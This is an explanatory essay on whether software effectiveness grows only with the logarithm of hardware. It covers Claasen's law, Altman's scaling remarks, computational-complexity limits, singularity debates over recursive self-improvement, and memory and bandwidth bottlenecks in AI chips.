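# Does the effectiveness of software grow only with the logarithm of hardware?

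## What the claim says and who has made it

Computers have become faster and larger by many orders of magnitude since the first electronic machines, but few users would say that their software has improved as much. Since the 1990s, engineers and forecasters have offered several versions of one explanation, that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware that runs it. If so, each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed improvement, and the twentieth doubling takes vastly more new hardware than the first.

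Hardware here means speed (operations per second), memory (how much the machine can hold) and bandwidth (how fast data moves between its parts). *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) similarly divides the history of the field into the storage, transportation and transformation of information. Effectiveness means how well a program does its task, on a scale that the speaker has to name, such as a chess rating, an error rate, the length of task it can finish or the money it earns.

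Much of the interest in the claim comes from a dispute about the technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of technical progress driven by machines that improve machines. People who expect a singularity argue that better software will help produce better computers and still better software, in a loop. A sceptic can answer that the loop will slow down if every step requires multiplying the hardware. Whether that answer works also depends on how strongly better software speeds up further progress, which the returns to hardware do not determine.

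### The formula

In symbols the claim is

E = a + b log₂(H).

H is the hardware, as a multiple of some reference machine, with all three resources growing together. E is effectiveness on the chosen scale. The constant a is the effectiveness of the reference machine, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and b is the gain from each doubling of H. Using base ten instead of base two would change only b, which would become the gain from each tenfold increase and be about 3.3 times as large.

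Effectiveness could instead grow linearly with hardware, E = a + cH, where each added unit of hardware yields the same gain. It could also follow a power law, E = kH^α, where each doubling of hardware multiplies effectiveness by the same factor.

A thousandfold increase in hardware is about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), so if effectiveness grows with the logarithm of hardware, it rises by about ten equal steps. The table illustrates this on an invented scale where the reference machine scores 100 and each doubling adds 10 points. In the linear column, the score is proportional to hardware.

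| Hardware | Doublings | Logarithm | Power law (exponent 0.5) | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 110 | 141 | 200 |
| 32 | 5 | 150 | 566 | 3,200 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 200 | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 300 | 102,400 | 104,857,600 |

The first hundred points of improvement under the logarithm take a thousand times the hardware, and the next hundred take a thousand times that.

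A power law with an exponent of one half differs greatly from a logarithm, but one with a much smaller exponent is hard to tell apart from it. With an exponent of 0.05, a program that starts at 100 points gains 3.5 points from the first doubling of hardware and 4.8 from the tenth. Either curve could fit noisy data over a thousandfold range. Over longer ranges the curves separate, because the gain per doubling keeps growing under the power law (the twentieth doubling adds 6.8 points) but stays constant under the logarithm.

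Hardware has grown exponentially for long periods. Under the claim, effectiveness therefore rises linearly over those periods. If hardware doubles every 18 months, a common statement of Moore's law, effectiveness rises by b every 18 months. Many people who make the claim never mention a logarithm and instead describe linear progress from exponential technology, which is equivalent.

### A bound, a trend or a judgement of usefulness

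People mean at least three different things by the claim, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most ambitious version is an upper bound on the best possible software. Here E is the effectiveness of the best program that could run on a machine of size H, whether or not anyone has written it. The claim is that no program will ever exceed a + b log₂(H). Measurements of existing programs cannot establish this, because somebody may write a better one. Only a mathematical argument about the task could. A single program that exceeds the bound on some machine disproves it for those values of a and b, but a defender can still raise a and keep b. Refuting the logarithm itself would take a method whose gain per doubling keeps growing as machines get larger.

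In a more modest version of the claim, the effectiveness of the programs people actually run rises by about the same amount with each doubling of the hardware of their day. A long series in which the gain per doubling drifted steadily upward or downward would refute this. But hardware and programs change together over the years, so anyone who reads the trend as the effect of hardware will credit it with gains that came partly from new methods. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that hardware might itself drive software, because better machines let researchers explore more ideas and make room for good algorithms that people already knew but could not use on smaller machines. An experimenter can isolate the effect of hardware by running one fixed program on machines of different sizes, though the result holds only for that program.

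Actual software can also do worse than a logarithm. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay on the website Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier claimed to observe a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software becomes slower and more bloated as processors and memory improve, until it has used up the added capacity. He admitted in the same passage that he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had got better and people were running larger databases. If he was right about most programs, that would count against a rising trend but not against the bound, because waste in existing programs is no evidence about the best possible program.

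The remaining version holds that the usefulness of a computer, as its users judge it, rises by the same amount with each doubling of the hardware. This could be true even where a program's output grows in direct proportion to the hardware. A photo program might process a thousand times as many pictures an hour as before, but an owner who takes fifty a week would barely notice. Evidence for or against this version has to come from users, such as what they would pay or how many hours they save. If it is right, a household will pay the same sum for each successive doubling of memory. If the household will pay more for each doubling than for the one before, this version is false for that household, whatever the machine's benchmarks show.

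### Claasen's law

The claim has no single canonical source. People state it in related forms that differ in what is inside the logarithm, and no familiar version includes speed, memory and bandwidth together.

The best-known form of the claim is Claasen's law, usefulness = log(technology). It is named after Theo Claasen, who was chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors in 2000 (Edwards, 2000, *Philips exec finds IP unusable, but necessary*). The law is usually dated to 1999. That year, in a paper for a conference on integrated circuits, *High speed*, Claasen (1999) questioned whether a microprocessor's clock speed is a good measure of what a piece of silicon can do. He also asked what the average consumer would gain from "endless boosts of computational power and bandwidth", and whether exponential developments would overwhelm them.

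*How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?*, an article in the September 1997 issue of the electronics magazine Elektor, had already stated the formula in words: "usefulness is a logarithmic function of technology". The article starts with transport. A horse cart covers thirty kilometres in a day, an early automobile in an hour and a supersonic aeroplane in a minute, and that improvement of roughly a thousandfold took centuries. Electronics improved by the same factor in ten to fifteen years, doubling every 12 to 18 months. Society nevertheless seemed to cope with little trouble, which the article explains by proposing that people perceive linear progress.

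This is weak evidence for a logarithm. People might also cope easily because most of the new capacity goes unused, or because firms and households take years to change their habits, and neither explanation requires a particular curve. The article is explicitly about perceived progress, so it belongs with the claims about users and is not evidence of how good a program could become.

Because the formula has no constants, readers can also make the mistake of using it to calculate how many times more useful one computer is than another. With memory in megabytes and logarithms to base two, a computer with 128 megabytes scores 7 and one with 256 scores 8. Doubling the memory therefore seems to add a seventh to the computer's usefulness, and doubling the usefulness seems to require 16,384 megabytes. With the same memory in kilobytes, the scores are 17 and 18, so the gain seems to be only a seventeenth,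 and doubling the usefulness seems to require nearly 17 million megabytes. The difference between the scores is one in either unit, but their ratio changes, so "twice as useful" has no meaning under the law until someone defines zero usefulness.

Chip designers still cite Claasen's law. Groeneveld (2023) uses it in *Astronomical Scaling*, slides for a talk in Montreux, to relate a smartphone's usefulness to its number of transistors. By his count, the number of transistors in Apple's phone chips grew about fiftyfold from 2010 to 2023. That is between five and six doublings, each of which adds the same amount of usefulness under the law. Many phone owners might find this plausible, but the example only illustrates the law and doesn't test it.

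### Kurzweil's remark and Swan's inference

The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil made a similar observation in the early 2000s, while discussing growth equations for technology with the roboticist Hans Moravec. He said that programs for chess and speech recognition had improved linearly as speed, memory and data grew exponentially. This is closer to a statement about software than Claasen's law is, since it names two tasks on which performance can be measured, and chess has long series of ratings. But it describes a trend and leaves open which inputs caused the gains, because all of them were growing at once, and data is not a property of the machine. Kurzweil is among the best-known believers in a coming singularity, so he evidently did not think linear gains of this kind ruled one out.

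The blogger Chris Swan drew the opposite conclusion in *Classen's law* (2009; the spelling is his), giving the law as his reason for being a "singularity non believer". He thought a real singularity would require usefulness to grow exponentially. If usefulness is the logarithm of technology, then technology would have to grow doubly exponentially, and engineers were already struggling to keep Moore's law going.

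The arithmetic is right. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds one step of usefulness above some starting level. For usefulness to double each period, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the hardware must be 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion times its original size. Hardware that grows at an ordinary exponential rate can't keep up with that sequence for long.

How much this proves depends on the meaning of "singularity", which has two senses that are easy to confuse. A technological singularity is a supposed event in history, the runaway acceleration described above. A finite-time singularity is a property of certain growth equations, whose solutions become infinite at a definite date. Exponential growth does not have this property, since a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. Doubly exponential growth is finite at every date too. But suppose the first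 doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, with each taking half as long as the one before. The times add up to two years, by which point the quantity has doubled infinitely many times. The equation dx/dt = x² behaves this way, because each doubling of x takes half as long as the last.

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so an equation with a finite-time singularity must fail before its critical date. Until it fails, it may still describe an extremely fast acceleration. A technological singularity does not require such an equation, because growth that is finite at every date could still be too fast for people to follow. Swan's condition was only that usefulness grow exponentially, which is much weaker than a finite-time singularity, and he argued that even this would not be met.

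Swan's premise about hardware has held up unevenly. In a reply under the post, he noted that manufacturers' roadmaps ran from the 45-nanometre chips of the time to 16 nanometres, which he thought "may really be the end of the road". Groeneveld lists Apple phone chips from a 45-nanometre process in 2010 to a 4-nanometre one in 2022. Nagy and colleagues report that information technology has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. If usefulness follows the logarithm of hardware, it would then grow faster than linearly. But Swan needed only to doubt that hardware would grow doubly exponentially, and growth can be faster than exponential without being that fast.

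The premise about usefulness is weaker. Swan also wrote the Wikipedia entry on the law, and a commenter objected to an example used for it, that a modern Ford Mondeo is not much more useful than a Model T for getting from one place to another. The commenter said that how one gets there matters too, and Swan agreed. The law therefore depends heavily on which measure of usefulness one chooses. The Mondeo offers a modest gain in hours per journey, but the gain in safety or comfort could be large.

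A bigger gap in the inference is that Swan treated technology as growing at its own pace, with usefulness lagging behind. In a self-improvement loop, better software would speed up the growth of the hardware or of the next software, and a consumer's opinion of a phone is little evidence of how large that effect would be. The equations Kurzweil and Moravec discussed describe this loop, and the computer scientist Edward Felten later addressed it in an argument against the singularity.

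### Research effort, and Altman's version

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of a series of posts, proposed a formula of the same form as Claasen's law for areas with many disparate problems, such as a field of research, lobbying for a range of policies, or successive innovations in an industry. Under his "law of logarithmic returns", the benefit is proportional to the logarithm of the resources invested plus a constant, "over a reasonable range". He drew on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research to support it. His law takes the logarithm of the resources spent on solving problems, whereas Claasen's takes the logarithm of the technology that results. A field could therefore follow his law while the effectiveness of the programs it produces depends on hardware in a quite different way.

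The most influential recent version comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Three Observations*, a post that Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog on 9 February 2025. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. His list does not include memory or bandwidth. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to build or run the model, so a slow computer running for a year can use as much compute as a fast one running for a week.

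Altman did not specify a scale for intelligence. He cited scaling laws, which he called accurate over many orders of magnitude, but these are fitted formulas for a model's prediction error. His post does not explain how to get from error to intelligence. He also did not present the logarithm as a limit on progress. He next observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the price per token (the small unit of text that models process) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Better methods, cheaper chips and thinner profit margins can all lower prices. To the extent that better methods caused the fall, the constant a in the formula is rising, and users get a better model from the same hardware.

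Altman's remaining observation conflicts with Claasen's law. He held that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Even if value only doubled with each equal step of intelligence, and each step required twice the resources, value would grow in direct proportion to resources. With super-exponential value it would grow faster still, and Altman concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. Swan also started from a logarithm, but had concluded that progress would feel linear at best. Altman put the logarithm between resources and intelligence, while Swan put it between technology and usefulness. Altman gave no measurement of value, and he leads a company that depends on the investment he was defending.

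## Why some problems yield only logarithmic returns

The versions of the claim described so far rest on observation. For some problems, logarithmic returns also follow from arithmetic, because each one-unit increase in the problem's size multiplies the number of steps a program needs.

### From the cost of a problem to the largest one solvable

Suppose a lock has n switches, each either up or down, and opens at only one setting, and a wrong setting gives no clue to the right one. There are 2^n settings, so a program that has to be sure of opening the lock may need 2^n attempts. A computer with time for S attempts can therefore be sure of opening a lock with at most log₂(S) switches. Doubling its speed lets it handle one more switch, whether the lock already has ten or fifty.

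This is the formula E = a + b log₂(H) again. Effectiveness is the number of switches, b is 1, and a is the number the reference machine could handle in the same time. If each added unit multiplies the required computation by c instead of 2, then b is 1/log₂(c). A smaller c makes progress faster, but as long as c is above 1, each doubling of speed still adds a fixed amount to effectiveness.

Many problems take far fewer than 2^n steps. Sorting a list of n items takes about n log₂(n) steps, and multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³. When a method takes n^k steps, the largest n it can solve in S steps is S^(1/k), which is a power law. Some methods take more than 2^n steps. A program that compares every order in which a salesman could visit n cities must check roughly n! orders (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers up to n).

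The table gives the largest problem that a computer can finish with a billion steps and with a trillion.

| Cost of size n | Billion steps | Trillion steps | Effect of the thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| n log₂(n) | 39.6 million | 28.8 billion | about 730 times larger |
| n² | 31,622 | 1,000,000 | about 32 times larger |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times larger |
| 2^n | 29 | 39 | 10 units more |
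| n! | 12 | 14 | 2 units more |

Returns are logarithmic only when the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem and size is what the user cares about, so they are not a general property of computers.

### Searching a game tree

The number of positions a chess program must examine grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. Counting each player's turn as one move, a search d moves deep reaches about 35^d positions, which is 1.5 million at a depth of four and 1.8 billion at a depth of six. A computer a thousand times as fast can look log(1,000)/log(35), or about 1.9, moves further. Doubling the speed adds about a fifth of a move.

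Programmers reduce this computation with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has fully searched one of its possible moves and found that it leads to an even game. It then starts on a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies captures its queen for nothing. The opponent would play that reply or a stronger one, so the second move must be worse than the first, and the program can skip the other 34 replies. The program still chooses a move just as good as a full search would, because it skips only positions that could not have affected the choice.

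The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves, and disappears if it always tries the weakest first. If it always tries the best first, one good reply is enough to dismiss each inferior move, so the search has to branch 35 ways only at every other level. For a search d moves deep, the number of final positions then falls from 35^d to about 2 × 35^(d/2). At a depth of six that means 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion, and a search twelve moves deep takes only about twice as much work as the full search to six. Good programs come fairly close to the best order by using shallow searches to guess which moves to try first.

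With ideal pruning, each extra move of depth in effect multiplies the work by the square root of 35, about 5.9, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds about 3.9 moves. Pruning doubles the constant b in the formula, but the work is still exponential in depth, so depth still grows only with the logarithm of speed. Programs that also skip moves that merely look unpromising lower the multiplier further, but they risk missing something important.

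Depth is not the same as playing strength, so how much strength a doubling of speed adds has to be measured. Some games also have a ceiling, because a program that already plays perfectly gains nothing from further doublings. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved completely.

### What mathematicians have proved

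These calculations describe particular programs. A limit on the best possible program requires a proof that no cleverer method exists.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns supplied such a proof for some problems in 1965. Their time hierarchy theorem implies that there are problems which a program can solve in about 2^n steps, but which no program can solve in 1.9^n steps on every input. For these problems, the input size that any possible program can always handle in a given time grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed. The proof uses an artificial problem, built from questions about what other programs do within a time limit. Generalised chess, played on boards of any size, is a more natural example. Mathematicians have proved that the number of steps needed to decide who wins grows exponentially with the size of the board. The result doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because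 its board has a fixed size and one enormous table could in principle hold the right move for every position.

For most hard problems of practical interest, the limits are conjectures. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a program can check that fast. For example, a program can quickly check whether a given route through n cities is shorter than 10,000 kilometres, though finding such a route may be hard. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no program can solve every case of this travelling-salesman problem in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

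Even P ≠ NP would not imply logarithmic returns. If solving a problem of size n took n^(log₂ n) steps, the number of steps would outgrow every fixed power of n. Yet increasing the available steps from a billion to a trillion would still raise the largest solvable n from 44 to 79, and the gain from each further doubling of steps would keep growing.

Showing that returns are only logarithmic requires a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The hypothesis is that the number of steps needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as c^n for some c above 1. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, so each doubling of speed lets a program handle one more variable in the same time. The best known methods take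 about 1.31^n steps, which raises the gain to about 2.6 variables, but the gain per doubling is still fixed.

### Typical cases and approximate answers

All these results concern exact answers to the hardest inputs of each size. Real inputs are often much easier. The sorting method Quicksort takes about n² steps in the worst case, but programmers use it widely because it is usually faster than rivals with better guarantees. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a travelling-salesman problem with 85,900 cities, for which researchers have found the shortest route. A method that needed 2^n steps would have taken a number of steps with more than 25,000 digits. Branwen also quotes Rintanen (2012) on a planning program that solved a SAT problem with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, excluding the time to translate the problem into SAT. Rintanen called such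 cases extreme and said that more typical ones have fewer than two million variables.

Accepting a slightly imperfect answer helps further. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Branwen admits that closing the last fraction of a per cent can take enormous computation. A user who only wants a good route could therefore have little need for more hardware, even if the same program has steeply diminishing returns when measured by the remaining error.

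Approximation has proven limits as well. In 3-SAT, setting each variable by a coin toss meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad showed in the 1990s that, unless P = NP, no program running in a fixed power of n steps can guarantee beating that share by any fixed margin, even when some setting meets every condition. This result, too, is about the hardest lists.

Code-breaking comes closest to the lock with n switches, because cipher designers choose hard cases and a nearly correct key is useless. Each bit added to a well-chosen key doubles the work of guessing it. But Branwen notes that intelligence agencies mostly steal keys, plant faults in hardware or read the data somewhere else instead of attacking the mathematics. The logarithm limits their guessing, which may be a small part of what they can do.

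### Complexity as an argument against the singularity

*The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), by the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, argues that no machine will rapidly bootstrap itself to a godlike intelligence, because the problems involved are too hard. His example is computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the field began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods need computation that grows with the square of the molecule's size. He thought designing a mind would be at least as hard.

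His example mixes methods whose cost grows as N² with exact methods whose cost grows exponentially. With a cost of N², a trillion times the computing power can handle a system a million times as large, but with the exact methods it adds only about 40 units. Naam also cited protein folding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many natural proteins by learning from known structures instead of simulating the physics step by step.

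Naam's best-known calculation contains a mistake. He wrote that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself (√2 divided by 2). But on his assumptions, a team with an intelligence of 1 had already built an AI with an intelligence of 2. With twice the team's ability, that AI should manage a design twice as hard, which under the N² rule means an intelligence of about 2.8. Branwen also observes that the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor.

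A follow-up post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, makes the argument better. A reader, Paul Baumbart, had graphed what happens under various assumptions about difficulty if an entity with an intelligence of 1 can create one with an intelligence of 2, which then creates the next. The curve levelled off for nearly every non-linear difficulty. One can reproduce this by hand under the N² rule, where the generations score 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and keep improving in ever smaller steps without passing 4.

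The levelling-off depends on giving each generation the same amount of computation. Naam said that the curves included any benefit from hardware the AI designed for itself, but not hardware improvements from other causes. Branwen nevertheless reads the model as one with fixed resources, and replies that one could equally say each doubling of intelligence needs more computation than the last. An AI able to earn money or obtain more machines would then have no particular reason to stop. This is a good objection to a fixed ceiling, but it does not show that the AI could get the machines quickly, and it would need a great many if difficulty grows exponentially.

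Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, makes a more careful case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his six arguments is that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". If hardware speed doubles every two years and a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, the largest n that can be solved in a given time grows by one every two years. If the problem takes n! steps, n grows more slowly. Faster hardware cannot solve undecidable problems, because no program gives the right answer to them in every case. Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, and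 that even a superhuman intelligence will not be able to solve some classes of problem.

That is surely true, but he does not show that improving an AI is one of those problems. A designer trying to improve an AI does not need the best possible one, or a method guaranteed to work on every conceivable design. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) presents a restricted model in which, in simulation, the time a self-improving system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the candidates are all the programs n bits long, the system needs roughly n steps, whereas exhaustive search takes 2^n. A model this simple is weak evidence about real AI research, but it shows that searching an exponentially large space need not take exponential time.

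Branwen breaks the complexity argument into steps: an AI faces hard problems, so it can solve only slightly larger ones than people can, so its rewards are only slightly greater, so the long-run consequences are small. He rejects nearly every step. One of his objections is that complexity theory ignores constant factors, while careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude. This objection is weaker where the cost is truly exponential. If the cost doubles with each unit of problem size, a thousandfold speedup adds only about ten units. The speedup matters much more for the many problems whose costs grow more slowly.

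Branwen's point about rewards doesn't depend on speed. A shipping company that removes the last one or two per cent of waste from its routes can gain a large advantage, because its profit margins are only a few per cent. Small advantages also accumulate. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. A given difference in Elo points always implies the same odds, and this one gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. Treating this as the chance of a win, he calculates that Komodo would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

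He also uses brains as an example of diminishing returns with enormous consequences. By his figures, a house mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. The cat's neuron count might suggest a tenfold advantage in catching mice, but its actual advantage seems smaller. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats, which is fewer than seven doublings, yet they have remade much of the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure, because brains also differ in structure and large bodies need more neurons to run them. Even so, the comparison seriously weakens any direct inference from small returns per doubling to small effects on the world.

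Branwen concludes that complexity classes are too general for us to infer much from them about what an AI could do, and that setting a useful limit would require detailed evidence linking computation to performance and performance to outcomes. His replies refute the claim that complexity theory rules out a singularity, but they don't show that a singularity is likely.

### Programs that improve themselves without outside information

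Matt Mahoney, a developer of data-compression software, also arrived at a logarithm, but by considering the information in a program instead of its running time. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to a mailing list about the singularity, Mahoney (2008) listed arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a program repeatedly produces a better version of itself. One argument against it was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity".

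Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since the shortest program has to contain nearly the whole list.

Taken literally, the statement about Turing machines is false. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008), in the same thread, quotes Peter de Blanc, who imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. It has infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original. At some point, therefore, a machine no more complex than the original must produce one that is more complex.

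Later that year Mahoney circulated a paper with a more exact result. As Yampolskiy reports it, the paper defines a goal as a function that scores a program's output, and a self-improving program as one that starts an endless sequence in which each version writes a successor that is better at the goal. Mahoney concludes that the complexity of the nth version is at most of order log n.

Anyone who has the first version and the number n can reproduce the nth version by letting each version write its successor until the count reaches n. Writing n takes about log₂(n) bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, and the instructions for the loop have a fixed length. The nth version therefore contains at most about log₂(n) bits more than the first. De Blanc's machine shows that a program can reach this limit, because a typical model number takes about log₂(n) bits to specify.

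The same bound can be stated in terms of running time. If a program has no outside input or true randomness, its state after t steps depends only on its starting state and t. Apart from the small extra terms, a computer performing a billion steps a second for a century would gain at most about 61 bits, which is less than eight characters of ordinary text.

The bound is correct, but it is a poor guide to how well a program works. De Blanc's machine gains complexity as fast as any closed program can without getting better at any task. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly points out that adding many random bits to a program greatly raises its complexity without making it any better at mathematics. Conversely, McCabe gives the example of a billion personal computers, which can do far more work than one but probably have only slightly more algorithmic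 complexity, since a short description can specify a billion copies.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a practical counterexample. It started with the rules of chess and random play, learned only from games against itself, and became stronger than the best chess program of its day. If its programmers had fixed the starting point of its random-number generator, the trained program would have contained at most about a hundred bits more information than the untrained one. Nearly all the improvement came from computation that turned the rules into skill.

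Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure improvements in speed because it doesn't take running time into account. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a program could find a provably faster program that draws the same conclusions, which most people would count as self-improvement. Mahoney's 2008 message makes a related argument that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. In a sense the successor is implicit in its maker, but it can still be more useful. The maker might need ten years to build it, and the successor could then answer in a second questions that would have taken the maker a decade.

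The bound does matter when a task requires facts that the program lacks. A program cannot work out how a coin landed in another room, however long it runs. *Contra Anton* also notes that a program must itself be highly complex to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Mahoney estimated that a human brain learns about a billion bits from the outside world, compared with ten million bits of genetic information. A closed program could not gain a billion bits in any realistic time, but a computer connected to the internet can download that many in seconds.

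Mahoney excluded such sources by definition. In September 2008 he told the list that RSI should use no information that was unavailable at the start, and that he would not count machine learning, human education or evolution. In the same message, which appears in *A model of RSI* (2008), he conceded that under his paper's definitions RSI was no different from a simple program that has a goal and would produce better output given more time. Two of his later remarks seem to conflict. In another mailing-list message, he wrote that he had shown self-improvement in a closed environment to be impossible, while Mahoney (2025), in *The Future of AI*, recalls showing that "even very simple programs can recursively self improve". The 2025 remark fits his definitions, but the claim of impossibility goes beyond his bound, which limits gains in complexity but not gains in speed or skill.

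A recent argument about language models also concerns outside information. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model's abilities collapse if it keeps training to match data it generated itself, with no lasting signal from outside. The paper explicitly exempts systems that continue to receive such a signal. It then argues that most singularity stories are not exempt, because they imagine systems that need little or no human intervention. But a system can learn from the world without people. An AI that runs its own laboratory experiments, for example, gets new information from every result.

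## How speed, memory and bandwidth limit each other

The formula E = a + b log₂(H) treats hardware as one quantity. That works while speed, memory and bandwidth all grow by the same factor. But they grow at different rates, and a surplus of one often can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, doubling a computer's arithmetic speed doesn't make a program run faster if it spends all its time fetching data.

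### Amdahl's law and the size of the problem

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967. Suppose a program spends 10 hours reading data and then 90 hours on arithmetic. A processor ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 19, so the program runs 5.3 times as fast. A processor a thousand times as fast cuts it to 10.09 hours, a 9.9-fold gain. No processor can achieve a tenfold gain, because the reading still takes 10 hours.

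In general, if a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 0.9, the first doubling of arithmetic speed makes the program 1.8 times as fast, but the tenth makes it less than one per cent faster. Under a logarithm, the tenth doubling would add as much as the first. Improving one resource alone can therefore give worse returns than the claim predicts.

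Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size, whereas people often buy a larger machine in order to solve a larger problem. In 1990 Xian-He Sun and Lionel Ni proposed a law for problems that grow until they fill the memory. If a machine gets m times as many processors and m times the memory, and the work that the processors can share grows by a factor G(m), the speed-up is

((1 − p) + p G(m)) / ((1 − p) + p G(m)/m).

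When G(m) is 1, the Sun–Ni law reduces to Amdahl's law. For multiplying n-by-n matrices, memory grows with n² and work with n³, so G(m) is m^1.5. With p at 0.9 and a hundred processors, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 9.2 and the Sun–Ni law gives 98.9. But the Sun–Ni figure is for a larger job, with a thousand times as much work to share among the processors, and that job takes about nine times as long as the original would on one processor.

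The time a user is willing to wait can determine whether speed or memory limits the size of a problem. Suppose 10,000 equations with 10,000 unknowns fill one processor's 800 MB of memory, and the processor takes an hour to do the main step in solving them. The combined memory of 1,024 such processors could hold 320,000 equations, but that step would take 32 hours even if the processors shared the work perfectly. Someone who needs the answer within an hour can solve only about 100,000 equations, leaving nine-tenths of the memory empty.

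### The roofline model

In Amdahl's example the computer reads first and calculates afterwards. Modern chips do both at once, so the slower activity determines the speed. Engineers describe this with the roofline model:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak arithmetic speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte).

The last term is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it reads. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The chip's memory supplies about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A program must therefore perform about 300 operations per byte to use all of the chip's arithmetic speed.

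A language model answering one user falls far short of that. It writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip normally has to read all of the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), the chip performs only about two operations for each byte of weights. If the weights occupy 70 GB, an H100, which reads 3.35 TB a second, can produce at most about 48 tokens a second. If each weight takes one byte, a token requires about 140 billion operations. The H100 could do that arithmetic more than 7,000 times a second, so over 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity goes unused, and faster arithmetic would not raise the limit of 48 tokens a second.

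Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, measured this effect on an Intel processor. They compared the running time of GPT-2, an early language model that writes one token at a time, with that of two sizes of BERT, which processes a whole text at once. GPT-2 was the slowest at every text length they tried, although it needed about as many operations as the smaller BERT and fewer than the larger one.

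Serving many users together changes the limit, because the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. With 32 users, each pass through the weights produces 32 tokens, one per user. If we ignore the memory each conversation needs, the 70 GB model would perform as follows.

| Users at once | Tokens a second in total | Tokens a second per user | Limiting resource |
|---|---|---|---|
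| 1 | 48 | 48 | Bandwidth |
| 32 | 1,530 | 48 | Bandwidth |
| 148 | 7,070 | 48 | Bandwidth and arithmetic equally |
| 300 | 7,070 | 24 | Arithmetic |

A faster arithmetic unit would not help the operator in the first row but would greatly help the one in the last, although both run the same model on the same chip.

Conversations also take up memory, because the model keeps intermediate results for all the text so far. Suppose each conversation needs half a gigabyte. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and the weights take up 70 GB, so only 20 conversations fit. The chip then reads all 80 GB to produce one token for each conversation, which gives about 840 tokens a second in total. With 160 GB of memory and the same bandwidth, 180 conversations would fit and the total would rise to about 3,770 tokens a second, though each user would get only 21 instead of 42. Doubling the memory more than quadruples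 the output because the weights don't grow, so the added memory can go to conversations.

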